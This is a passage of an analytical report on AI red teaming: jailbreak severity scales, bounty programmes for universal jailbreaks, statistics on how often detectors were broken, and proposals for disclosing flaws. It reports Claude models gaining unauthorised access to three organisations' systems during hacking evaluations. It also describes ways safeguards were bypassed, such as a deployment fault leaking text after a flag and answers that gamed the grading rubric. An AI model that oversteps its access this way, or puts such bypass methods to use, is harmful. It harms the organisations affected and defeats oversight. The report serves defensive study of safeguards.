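| Agreed scope | Systems and methods the testers may use | Models, kinds of harm and methods the testers may use | Often, though research papers seldom mention it |
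| Model of the attacker | Who would attack, with what skills and resources | Who would send the harmful query, and how hard they would try | Rarely explicit |
| Severity rating | A shared public scale | A score for how much a jailbreak helps an attacker | Private scales, with shared ones still at the proposal stage |
| Reproducible report | The steps that trigger the flaw | The whole conversation, the model version and the number of tries | Conversations yes, counts of tries much less |
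| Repair | A patch | New training for the detector or the model, or a new rule | At some companies, without agreed deadlines |
| Retest | The same attack on the patched system | The attack and its variants, many times over, plus harmless queries | By some companies and outside testers, with no common requirement |

### Permission and scope

Before a security exercise, the testers and the system's owner usually agree on rules of engagement, which set out the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate and the legal position. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI red teams do the same.

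Content testers need permission because developers' usage policies forbid people to probe for harmful replies. Contracts exempt hired red-teamers and programme terms exempt bounty participants, but other outsiders may have no exemption. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that cover ordinary security research.

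A red-teamer who asks for ransomware with the company's permission types much the same words as a criminal would, so the request is useful for training a detector.

The scope determines which harms the training data will cover, since an exercise limited to chemical weapons supplies no examples of self-harm. Sinha and colleagues examined which stages of an exercise were reported in 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, all collected by an earlier review. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when the two sides would agree on the scope. This may exaggerate the gap, because researchers can easily leave the paperwork out of a paper, and companies often do instruct human red-teamers on what is off limits.

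When the model under test can act on other computers, the scope of the test has to cover which systems the model can reach as well as which topics the testers may ask about. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests of their hacking skills and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

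### Choosing an attacker to imitate

Security testers describe a likely attacker's goals, resources and usual techniques, then look for the flaws that attacker would exploit. A content red team could likewise distinguish between a bored teenager with a jailbreak from a forum and a trained chemist willing to spend months on the problem. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes separate red-teaming specifications for different levels of attacker, from persistent groups without state backing to well-resourced nation states.

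Sinha and colleagues say that AI red teams often fail to do this rigorously. They repeat the criticism that jailbreak researchers pursue small gains in attack success rate and overlook easier ways to get the same information, such as a web search.

The choice also affects what a detector learns. Many of the jailbreaks in WildChat were copies of ones already circulating online, so a training set of only ingenious new attacks would represent few of the people who actually try to jailbreak a model. For nerve agents, though, detecting the rare expert may matter most.

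### Rating severity

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard, scores software flaws from 0 to 10. The score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with the damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. An AI model's reply that explains how to make a weapon does none of those three kinds of damage, because the system is still working and nobody has stolen or altered anything.

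Researchers have extended the CVSS standard to AI systems. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) applies it to a language model in a healthcare setting. For threats with no matching software flaw on record, the researchers adapted the scores of similar flaws and documented their reasons. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) also uses CVSS but warns that it gives a limited view. An insider threat, for example, gets the same severity whether a company runs the model on its own machines or on someone else's.

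In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft scale made for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The US government had suspended access to the company's Claude Fable 5 model, reportedly over such a jailbreak, and Anthropic said the incident showed that the industry had no consistent way of evaluating them, as Quartz reported. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the draft as explicitly modelled on CVSS. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions:

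- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How easily can someone turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can attackers find it?

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the answer to the first question is "no further", the jailbreak gets a 0 whatever its other scores would be.

Anthropic illustrates that first question with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but one that does so today scores 0 because every scanner detects it. A severity label in a training set can therefore go out of date without any change to the example or the policy, so it makes sense to store the date and the reasons with the label.

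Ferreira (2026) reported in November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had also proposed a CVSS-style rating. Until companies agree on a shared rating, each grades reports by its own criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that these criteria are often secret, that a flaw one company considers critical may matter little to another, and that companies have a motive to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Developers who combine data from several companies therefore can't assume that "high severity" means the same thing in each.

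### Reports and repairs

A good report of a software flaw lists the steps that reproduce it. A chatbot's failure is harder to reproduce, because the model's output is partly random and it may refuse a request it answered the day before. A useful report therefore includes the whole conversation, the model version, and how many attempts succeeded and failed. Srivastava and colleagues suggest repeating a test many times to get at least a rough success rate.

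A detector's developers can add the attack in a report to the training data even if the security team can't reproduce the result, because an attack that worked only once in 50 tries is still a harmful query.

*From bugs to bypasses*, from the UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre, explores how far security practice can help companies handle such reports. Professional Security says the resulting advice builds on the centre's toolkit for disclosing software flaws, and warns that companies without the right processes might mishandle reports.

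Developers disagree most about repair. Google has said fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and gives this as a reason for not running a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Peng and colleagues' experiments with retrained detectors support this, at least for attacks that resemble the examples. Both positions have merit, because developers can block a known method quickly but may take years to remove the weakness that made it possible, or never manage to.

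A developer's effort also affects how well its safeguards hold. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, the safety non-profit that Gleave runs, tested four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use, so the companies with weaker safeguards could apparently have done much better with known methods. But a model that held in one test isn't safe from every attack, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

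AI companies have no common binding deadline for acting on reported flaws. *AI Security Priorities* proposes deadlines of two weeks for urgent flaws and four for high-priority ones, followed by a retest. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported in December on a researcher who alleges that one jailbreak of Anthropic's chatbots still works and that the company doesn't answer emails about its mistakes.

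### Failures that come and go

Testers usually express a model's weakness as a probability. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For attempts to get help with chemical weapons, the figures in November 2026 were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

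chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 51% at the lower rate and 95% at the higher one. The true figures could be lower, because some attacks may never work however often someone repeats them. Still, a success rate that seems low offers little protection against a patient attacker unless the company notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

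Retesting is also harder when a jailbreak works only some of the time. Suppose a reported jailbreak works once in 20 tries. The developer retrains the detector, then runs the jailbreak ten more times, and it fails each time. That would happen 60% of the time even if the retraining had achieved nothing. To rule this out with 95% confidence, the developer needs 59 failures in a row. A single success wouldn't prove that the retraining was useless either. If it had cut the success rate to 1%, the jailbreak would still work at least once in 59 tries about 45% of the time.

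Red teams also have to check in a retest that the fix hasn't created new problems, as Majumdar and colleagues recommend. For a detector, the obvious problem is false alarms. A retest that used only attacks would miss them, because a detector that blocked every message mentioning chemistry would pass.

Even a thorough repair may leave the underlying weakness in place. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes a machine-learning model, so its flaws are often hard to identify precisely but can be easy to exploit. Sinha and colleagues give the example of image classifiers, which can be fooled by specially altered pictures. Researchers have studied this problem for more than a decade and made little progress.

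Sinha and colleagues nevertheless deny that unfixable flaws set AI apart. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that routes traffic across the internet is insecure but too entrenched to replace. Security engineers cope by blocking known attacks, making others harder to carry out and adding further layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unfixable AI weakness as a class and recording each method of exploiting it as a separate flaw. Detectors can learn from each recorded method and serve as one of the extra layers. But Spectre is an exception in a field where a small change to the code often solves the problem, whereas flaws without a general fix seem closer to the norm in language models.

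### When harm depends on who is asking

Security testers can usually tell whether an attack worked, because they either reached the protected file or didn't. Whether a chatbot's reply is a failure depends on its operator's policy and often on who asked. Anthropic's description of Fable 5's cyber detectors shows how far this goes. The company sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What the detectors should do |
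|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches | Allow, with some false alarms |

Penetration testing is itself white-hat work. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate requests for help with it differ from harmful ones only in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The detectors can't reliably distinguish the two, so the company expects to block such requests, including those from authorised testers, until it can limit access to people it trusts.

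The standard answer to this in security is to verify the person and grant access accordingly. That would help the tester but not the labeller, because the same sentence would be harmful from one account and harmless from another. A detector that is given only the text can't learn the difference, so the application would have to combine the detector's score with information about the account.

Policies also differ over what counts as a flaw. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that its developer gives it, and treats getting Claude to reveal them as out of scope. A company that keeps its instructions secret might treat the same conversation as a serious leak. Neither label is wrong, but a developer who merged the two companies' data would train a detector on contradictory examples.

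### Harm without an attacker

A chatbot can harm people even when nobody attacks it. They may trust its wrong medical advice, become dependent on it or sink deeper into a delusion as it agrees with them. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to look for such overreliance and for slower effects, such as changes in people's behaviour and work.

Most of the borrowed practices assume an adversary, so they fit poorly when a chatbot harms an ordinary user. A tester can't describe the resources and attack techniques of someone who is merely lonely. Anthropic's severity scale covers only hacking and would be difficult to extend to these harms, because "ease of weaponization" has no sensible meaning when a chatbot encourages a user's delusion. Authorisation also matters less, because the user is using the product as intended.

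Sinha and colleagues accept that these risks go beyond ordinary cybersecurity, which mainly concerns harm to organisations. They advise teams that test for psychological harm to consult psychologists or sociologists. They also describe a more unusual case, in which an AI agent pursues aims its developers never intended, so the software itself is the adversary and the nearest parallel in security is a disloyal employee.

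For harms without an attacker, users' own reports and conversations are therefore a better source of examples than simulated attacks.

### The case for joining cybersecurity

In 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* said it was unclear what AI red teaming meant. Three of its five authors later helped write *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which argues that AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming and should adopt its methods, much as cyber red teams earlier adapted to cloud services and internet-connected devices.

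An AI product usually consists of one or more models inside layers of ordinary software, and an attacker will take whichever route is easiest. A team that tests only the model or only the software may therefore miss the easiest way in. Parts that are safe separately can also fail in combination, and a product can be secure even if the model inside it isn't, provided the controls around the model are good enough.

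In support, Sinha and colleagues note that all 99 AI papers described exploiting an AI component, while none of the 69 cyber papers did. They also describe a case of poor coordination. Researchers found a way to extract a model's training data and told OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. CISA's *AI Red Teaming* (2024) similarly classes AI red teaming as a subset of testing and evaluation, in which software engineers have more than 40 years of experience, and urges AI evaluators to avoid "reinventing the wheel".

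Opponents answer that AI systems are fundamentally different from other software. Some want separate disclosure centres and bounty programmes with their own rules. They fear that following cybersecurity practice would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't distinguish between an AI problem and a software problem.

That reply is convincing for an AI agent that reads email and runs code, because an attacker might use the model to get into the company's systems. It is less convincing for a chatbot user who wants a bomb recipe, because the chatbot's answer is itself the harm and the user doesn't need to break into anything else.

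The evidence for a combined team is also limited. The counts show that the two groups write about different things, but not that combining them would uncover more flaws or produce better training examples. The Google case supports sharing reports between companies, which a separate AI centre could arrange just as well. For collecting harmful queries, the borrowed methods look most useful in keeping records, choosing realistic attackers and retesting, but they offer little help in deciding what to label harmful.

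### What attacks on models leave out

Majumdar and colleagues make a different criticism, that red teaming has narrowed to attacking models and neglects the wider system and how people use it. They propose two levels of red teaming: a micro level, where the team attacks the model, as most teams do now, and a macro level, where it examines the product through seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the start, the team asks whether the problem needs AI. During design, it asks how users might come to rely on the product too much. Once the product is running, it checks the monitoring, including whether staff have begun to ignore real alarms because of false ones.

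Checking whether anyone reads the alerts matters for detectors, because an attack on the model would never reveal that nobody does. CSET has noted that the term "red teaming" has also lost some of its meaning, since some experts consider attacks through prompts closer to stress testing than to cyber red teaming.

Still, stress testing with many varied prompts is roughly what a developer needs to train a detector. A definition of red teaming that covers everything from the first idea to the deletion of old data may also make a red team's purpose unclear, since managers, lawyers and auditors are already responsible for much of that work.

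Majumdar and colleagues support their case mainly with history and other people's criticisms. They don't measure how many harms the narrow approach misses, or show that the broad one catches them. They recommend many security practices themselves, such as standard flaw reports and coordinated disclosure. They admit that this assumes a transfer from cybersecurity that "may not hold", because AI systems behave probabilistically and depend on their social setting.

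Majumdar and colleagues therefore disagree with Sinha and colleagues less than it first appears. Both papers criticise teams for testing only the model and want them to test the system around it too. Sinha and colleagues expect security expertise to supply most of the breadth this testing lacks, while Majumdar and colleagues also want policy experts, ethicists and affected communities to take part from the beginning.

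### Everyday harms

A more radical criticism is that thinking in terms of security hides everyday harms, because it directs attention to adversaries and lets experts decide what counts as a threat. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) takes up this concern. Digital Government Hub, an online library that lists the report, says it argues for a broader approach that gives the public a central role, addresses imbalances of power and goes beyond technical stress testing.

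Some of the evidence on collecting harmful queries supports the criticism. The South Korean students who red-teamed chatbots for prejudice against regional universities drew on experiences that a security tester probably would not have had. Users who report chatbots have described distress and stereotyping, which can occur even when nobody is attacking the system. A detector trained only on examples from simulated attackers would probably be poor at detecting these harms.

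A red team can include stereotyping in its scope and hire people who have experienced it. Permission, careful records and retesting would work just as well for this kind of testing, and would give the participants some protection. But the company writes the scope, and it is unlikely to include a harm that nobody there has noticed. Public participation is most valuable for finding those harms. It is much less useful for testing answers about nerve agents, because few members of the public could tell a dangerous answer from nonsense and a company has good reason not to let them try.

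## Does paying outsiders to attack a detector improve it?

Paying outsiders to attack a detector probably improves it, but how much is unclear. Paid attackers found serious flaws in all four designs of weapons detector that Anthropic compared in 2026, though they found fewer in the newer designs for the same amount of effort. But the company also changed the prizes, the questions and the models being guarded, and it never compared a detector developed with a bounty to one developed without one.

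### How a content-safety bounty works

An ordinary bug bounty pays for a flaw that engineers can reproduce and fix. When the flaw is a harmful reply, someone first has to decide whether it is harmful enough to deserve payment. Anthropic's programme gives every participant the same short list of harmful questions and scores the model's answers against a rubric. Participants try to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on all or most of the list.

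To build the rubric, Sharma and colleagues have a model without safeguards answer each question several times, and a language model lists the details that keep coming up. A grader, also a language model, then looks for those details in the participant's answer. If the rubric lists 12 details and the unguarded answers contain ten of them on average, the participant's answer passes if it contains at least five, half the unguarded score.

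The payment rises with the number of questions answered, because making a weapon takes many steps and an amateur would need help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting answers for all ten steps of a ten-step process is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This understates a real attacker's chances, because the model treats the steps as independent and leaves out retries with a different jailbreak. But it explains why a company would pay much more for a jailbreak that works on every question.

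Participants also sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, they may say that they took part, but they need the company's consent to publish a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. The questions and the details of the detectors are secret too. Anthropic may indefinitely keep and use everything participants submit, including failed attacks, for safety research and model development.

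### What the programmes pay for

| Programme | Who can take part | What it pays for | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Accepted applicants | New universal jailbreaks that draw out answers about biological threats | Up to $35,000 each |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Anyone who applies through the public programme | Mainly harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of company information and account abuse | From $250 |
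| OpenAI Bio Bounty, July 2026 | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that pass a biosafety challenge | $50,000, less for partial wins |
| Gray Swan contest, October 2026 | The public | Hijacking AI agents | $300,000 in total |

Only Anthropic's programme and the Bio Bounty pay for the kind of attack that a harmful-query detector is meant to stop. In *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, OpenAI (2026) excludes ordinary jailbreaks, such as those that produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine. It may still reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix.

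Anthropic raised its top prize for a universal jailbreak from $15,000 in August 2024 (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*) to $25,000 in May 2025 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared seven AI companies in mid-2025, Anthropic was the only one paying for universal jailbreaks.

OpenAI soon followed with its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), which offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to all of the programme's ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same top prize for getting answers to five questions from a fresh chat without triggering the moderation system. OpenAI doubled the prize to $50,000 in July and made the programme permanent, starting with GPT-5.6 (*OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026).

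Finding other kinds of flaw can pay better. In November OpenAI raised the top payment in its bug bounty programme to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is more than three times the Bio Bounty's prize.

Gray Swan's contest shows a similar shift in what sponsors want. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes, with new challenges each week until 2 November. Contestants tried to hijack agents through instructions hidden in material the agents would read, such as web pages. Their attacks could help train a detector for hidden instructions but would add little to a collection of harmful queries from users.

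Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. The best performer in the company's first contest, in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots, but setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill. The platform still has about 15,000 members, though Fredrikson said the number would have fallen without a lot of work to keep them interested. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites its best performers to work on real tests.

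### The 2025 campaign

Sharma and colleagues reported the first large test of Anthropic's detectors by bounty hunters. About 800 people applied, and the company invited 405, nearly all of them after a language model graded their applications for effort, skill and ethics. The team counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the detectors blocked them at least three times. Over two months, participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report.

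Anthropic put the total effort at over 3,000 hours, a cautious figure. Its average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% range from 3,242 to 7,417. The team based the estimate on usage logs and on hours reported by some participants, who may have exaggerated. Anthropic paid out $95,000, including small fees for answering surveys, or about $20 per hour at the average estimate.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Participants submitted 113 reports, of which 85 were valid. Nine reports contained passing answers to more than six of the ten questions. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained passing answers to more than five questions, and no participant passed more than six across all their reports. More than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest question and only four to the hardest, so someone might well have found a universal jailbreak if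 all ten questions had been easy.

One report did seem to succeed on all ten, but because of a fault in the deployment. The detector correctly flagged the harmful replies, but participants could still receive up to 128 tokens of text after the flag. More training data would not have fixed this fault, and testing the detector alone would not have revealed it. Cunningham and colleagues found similar faults in later work and now regard reliable infrastructure as a security requirement.

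Sharma and colleagues also found problems with the scoring. Many of the highest-scoring answers they read had earned points from the rubric without giving much usable help. They concluded that participants had mostly beaten the scoring rather than the detectors. A developer who labelled every paid-for answer as dangerous would therefore mislabel some of the training data.

The main reason for caution is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, and a detector that blocks that much is bound to be hard to get past. Sharma and colleagues later built a more practical version, which covered chemical weapons and refused far less. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but the participants in this campaign never attacked it.

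A public demo in February 2025 went less well. Anthropic reports that for a week anyone could try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The company counted as serious the 339 participants who got it to answer at least one, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but then four people did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. It had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and it paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

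### The 2026 results

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs: their own version of the 2025 pair of detectors, the exchange detector that replaced it, and two systems with a first stage that uses less compute. In this table, a serious flaw is an attack that drew passing answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Attackers' queries | Serious flaws | Flaws per million queries |
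|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange detector | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The exchange detector's rate is less than half that of the older pair, but 15 flaws are few enough for luck to matter. Suppose the two designs were equally weak. The exchange detector received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so each flaw would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. If the flaws were independent, the chance that two or fewer of the 15 did so is

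0.755^15 + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755^14 + 105 × 0.245^2 × 0.755^13 ≈ 0.25.

A split this favourable would therefore arise about one time in four even if the new design were no better. Treating the older pair's measured rate as exact gives a slightly lower chance, one in five. The flaws may not be independent, since someone who has found one attack can often find a similar one, and this would make such a split even more likely to arise by luck.

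The evidence for the newer designs is stronger when their results are combined. Together they had eight serious flaws in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. A difference that favourable would arise by chance about one time in 22, but I would not put much weight on the exact odds because the tests differed.

The older pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange detector and the two-stage version guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the two-stage version and the final system, Anthropic also replaced half of the questions, gave participants sample questions with their rubrics, and raised the top prize to $35,000. Those changes should have helped attackers, so the table may understate the improvement. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged participants from working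 on such attacks.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The only serious flaw took one attacker 30 hours to find, and nobody got passing answers to all eight questions. With a single flaw, the true rate of serious flaws could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 28 per million queries, a range that includes the older pair's rate of 18.7.

### Refusals and computing costs

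A detector that has fewer flaws only because it blocks more has not improved. The practical 2025 version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The final 2026 system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a month-long trial. It adds roughly 1% to computing costs when it guards Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

Anthropic describes the change in refusals as an 87% drop, which overstates the new system's improvement. The 0.38% figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues also measured all four of their designs on production traffic, which is a fairer comparison.

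| Design | Production traffic refused | Computation, relative to the older pair |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange detector | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system | 0.050% | 3.5% |

By this measure, refusals fell by just under a third between the older pair and the final system, and were even lower for the two designs in between. The saving in computation is much larger and harder to dispute. It also matters for safety, because a company is more likely to run a detector on all its traffic if doing so takes almost no computation.

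### From an attack to a better detector

The attacks helped Anthropic in several ways besides adding training examples. Further testing of the 2025 design revealed two broad classes of attack that it handled badly, so Cunningham and colleagues built the exchange detector. More examples might not have fixed this, because the older detectors judged queries and replies separately.

Developers can also use old attacks to compare designs. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the prompts from their 2025 campaign. A model with only its refusal training gave passing answers to about 14% of them. Adding a detector for queries cut this to 2%, and adding another for replies cut it to 0.5%. Their improved detectors did even better, but nobody had designed these attacks to beat them, so the result probably overstates their strength. Testing a new design properly requires new attacks, and Cunningham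 and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may build detectors that do well mainly on those tests.

Outsiders can also improve a detector without being paid a bounty. Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026 because of a jailbreak by Amazon researchers, who got the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to supply a way of exploiting one. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when the model returned on 1 July, it had a new detector that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

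Anthropic admitted that the new detector flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Also, the detector's blocking 99% of one known technique is weak evidence that it will block the next one. The company opened a separate HackerOne programme for reports of jailbreaks that help with hacking.

### Few payouts and private decisions

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises these programmes as too narrow and too secretive. It reports that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six flaws, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The most likely reason, according to the post, is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. It also suggests that too few people may have known about the programme, or that OpenAI may have been interpreting the rules narrowly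 to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't say which reports it accepts or why.

The low payments are weak evidence about jailbreak bounties, since this programme excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic paid out $95,000 and $55,000, so a company can pay substantial sums even when few people, or none, win the top prize. The complaint about secrecy is more convincing, because Anthropic's terms reserve decisions to its "sole criteria and discretion", and participants in the 2025 campaign learned only which of their answers had passed, not their scores.

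The public demo shows how much depends on such decisions. Four people answered all eight questions, but Anthropic judged that only one had a fully universal jailbreak and called another borderline. The automated grader also made mistakes, refusing to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic found that a better grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions, and it regraded the two participants who had fallen one question short. Anthropic published these details, which most participants in a private programme can't expect.

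The post also objects to a rule that attacks must work at least half the time. OpenAI applies that rule to attacks that hijack a user's agent, where it makes the company's checks easier. The objection is sound for weapons, because a terrorist may need only one success.

The post recommends publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, with unsafe details removed. That would help testers decide what is worth their time and let outsiders check whether a company pays fairly. It also recommends that companies study whether their bounties make any difference. A company could do this for a detector by training one version with the bounty's attacks and one without, then having new attackers test both.

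### What an unclaimed prize proves

An unclaimed prize shows that no participant handed over a winning attack on the terms offered. How reassuring that is depends on how hard they tried. If universal jailbreaks turn up at random and at a steady rate, then finding none in a given number of hours rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above

3 / hours of effort.

For the 4,720 hours of the 2025 campaign, the limit is about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. The demo's single jailbreak in about 3,700 hours is consistent with this, even though the campaign sounds like a success for the detector and the demo like a failure. For the final system's 1,736 hours, the limit is about one per 580 hours, which ten people working full time would put in within a week and a half.

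The results also depend on who takes part. Nobody in the bounty programme fully broke the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts did. An unclaimed prize is therefore much better evidence that a detector can withstand hobbyists than that it can withstand a well-funded group.

The size of the prize affects who tries. Earning $35,000 for 100 hours of work is generous if success is certain, but a tester who expects a 5% chance of success would earn $17.50 an hour on average, and a skilled tester can earn more elsewhere. A fixed prize becomes less attractive as the detector gets stronger, so it may go unclaimed because the best testers have stopped trying. Raising the prizes, as both companies have done, is a sensible response.

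Other conditions make a bounty easier than a real attack. Participants in the 2025 tests learned which answers had passed, but a real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the demo's detectors unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them. A successful jailbreak may also leave the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Because bounty conditions favour the attacker, a failed attack is more reassuring than it would be under realistic conditions, and a successful one is somewhat less alarming.

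People outside a private programme may not know whether anyone has won the prize. The non-disclosure agreement for OpenAI's April 2026 round covered every prompt, reply, finding and message, so a winner could not have announced the win without the company's permission.

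## How are flaws reported, and who is protected when reporting them?

Someone who finds a way past a detector has to report it to someone who can fix it, and may have broken the company's terms just by looking for it. People in software security have worked on both problems for about 30 years. AI companies have adopted some of their solutions, but these work less well for harmful replies than for software.

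### From discovery to repair in software

Suppose a researcher finds that a forum's software lets one user read another's private messages. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher sends the software's maker steps to reproduce the problem, and publishes only after a patch is available. The flaw also gets a number in CVE, a public catalogue managed by the non-profit MITRE, so anyone running the software can check whether they are exposed. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that following this process also protects researchers, because it shows good faith and helps them avoid legal conflict.

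The routine doesn't force anyone to fix a reported flaw. If the maker rejects the report, the researcher can only go public and hope that others take it up. Makers who accept a report can still be slow to act. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes dozens of flaws that the firm Alt Security found in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. The five flaws that the firm had identified publicly had fixes, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. Publicity may have sped up the five repairs, or the firm may have waited for the fixes before identifying those flaws publicly.

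CVE also covers only harm to a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, as does the CVSS severity scale, so a weakness in a detector may not qualify. When the security firm Skylight Cyber reported a weakness in Cylance's malware detector, the coordination centre CERT published a note about it, but the weakness never got a CVE number.

### The version proposed for AI

Cattell and colleagues replace "vulnerability" with "flaw", which they define as "any unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope". The developer defines the intent and scope in an expanded model card, a public document that describes the system. The intent covers what the system is for and how well it should perform, and the scope covers its limits, including known problems that the developer can't or won't fix in the next year. A report has to show that the system behaved differently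 from what the card describes.

Take the detector for forged doctor's notes again, and suppose that its developer promises in the card to catch 95% of requests for forged documents. A tester gets 20 such requests past it. The finding would then go through these steps:

1. The tester submits the requests and the replies, and explains which promise they break.
2. The developer checks that the examples really show what the tester claims.
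3. The developer decides whether the behaviour is within the scope and contradicts the intent.
4. If the developer rejects the report, the tester can appeal to an independent panel.

The developer may also reject a report on statistical grounds, which has no real counterpart in software. A detector that catches 95% of requests, as promised, will still miss about 20 if a tester tries 400. If the tester tried only 25 and got 20 through, chance could hardly explain it, and the tester has probably found a method. The same 20 examples can therefore be trivial or serious, depending on how many requests the tester tried, which testers often leave out of their reports. Cattell and colleagues accept, though, that certain failures are unacceptable even once, and a usable answer about nerve agents would presumably be one of them.

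The panel exists because the developer is often the only party that can check a claim. If the developer's evidence is too sensitive to show the tester, the panel can review it privately. Once a report succeeds, the developer keeps the examples and reruns them on later versions, since a fix in one version may not carry over to the next.

The proposal suits detectors in that it lets a developer admit in the language model's card that the model may produce hate speech, and promise in the whole system's card that a detector blocks it. Hate speech that reaches a user is then a reportable flaw, even though the developer disclosed that the model could write it.

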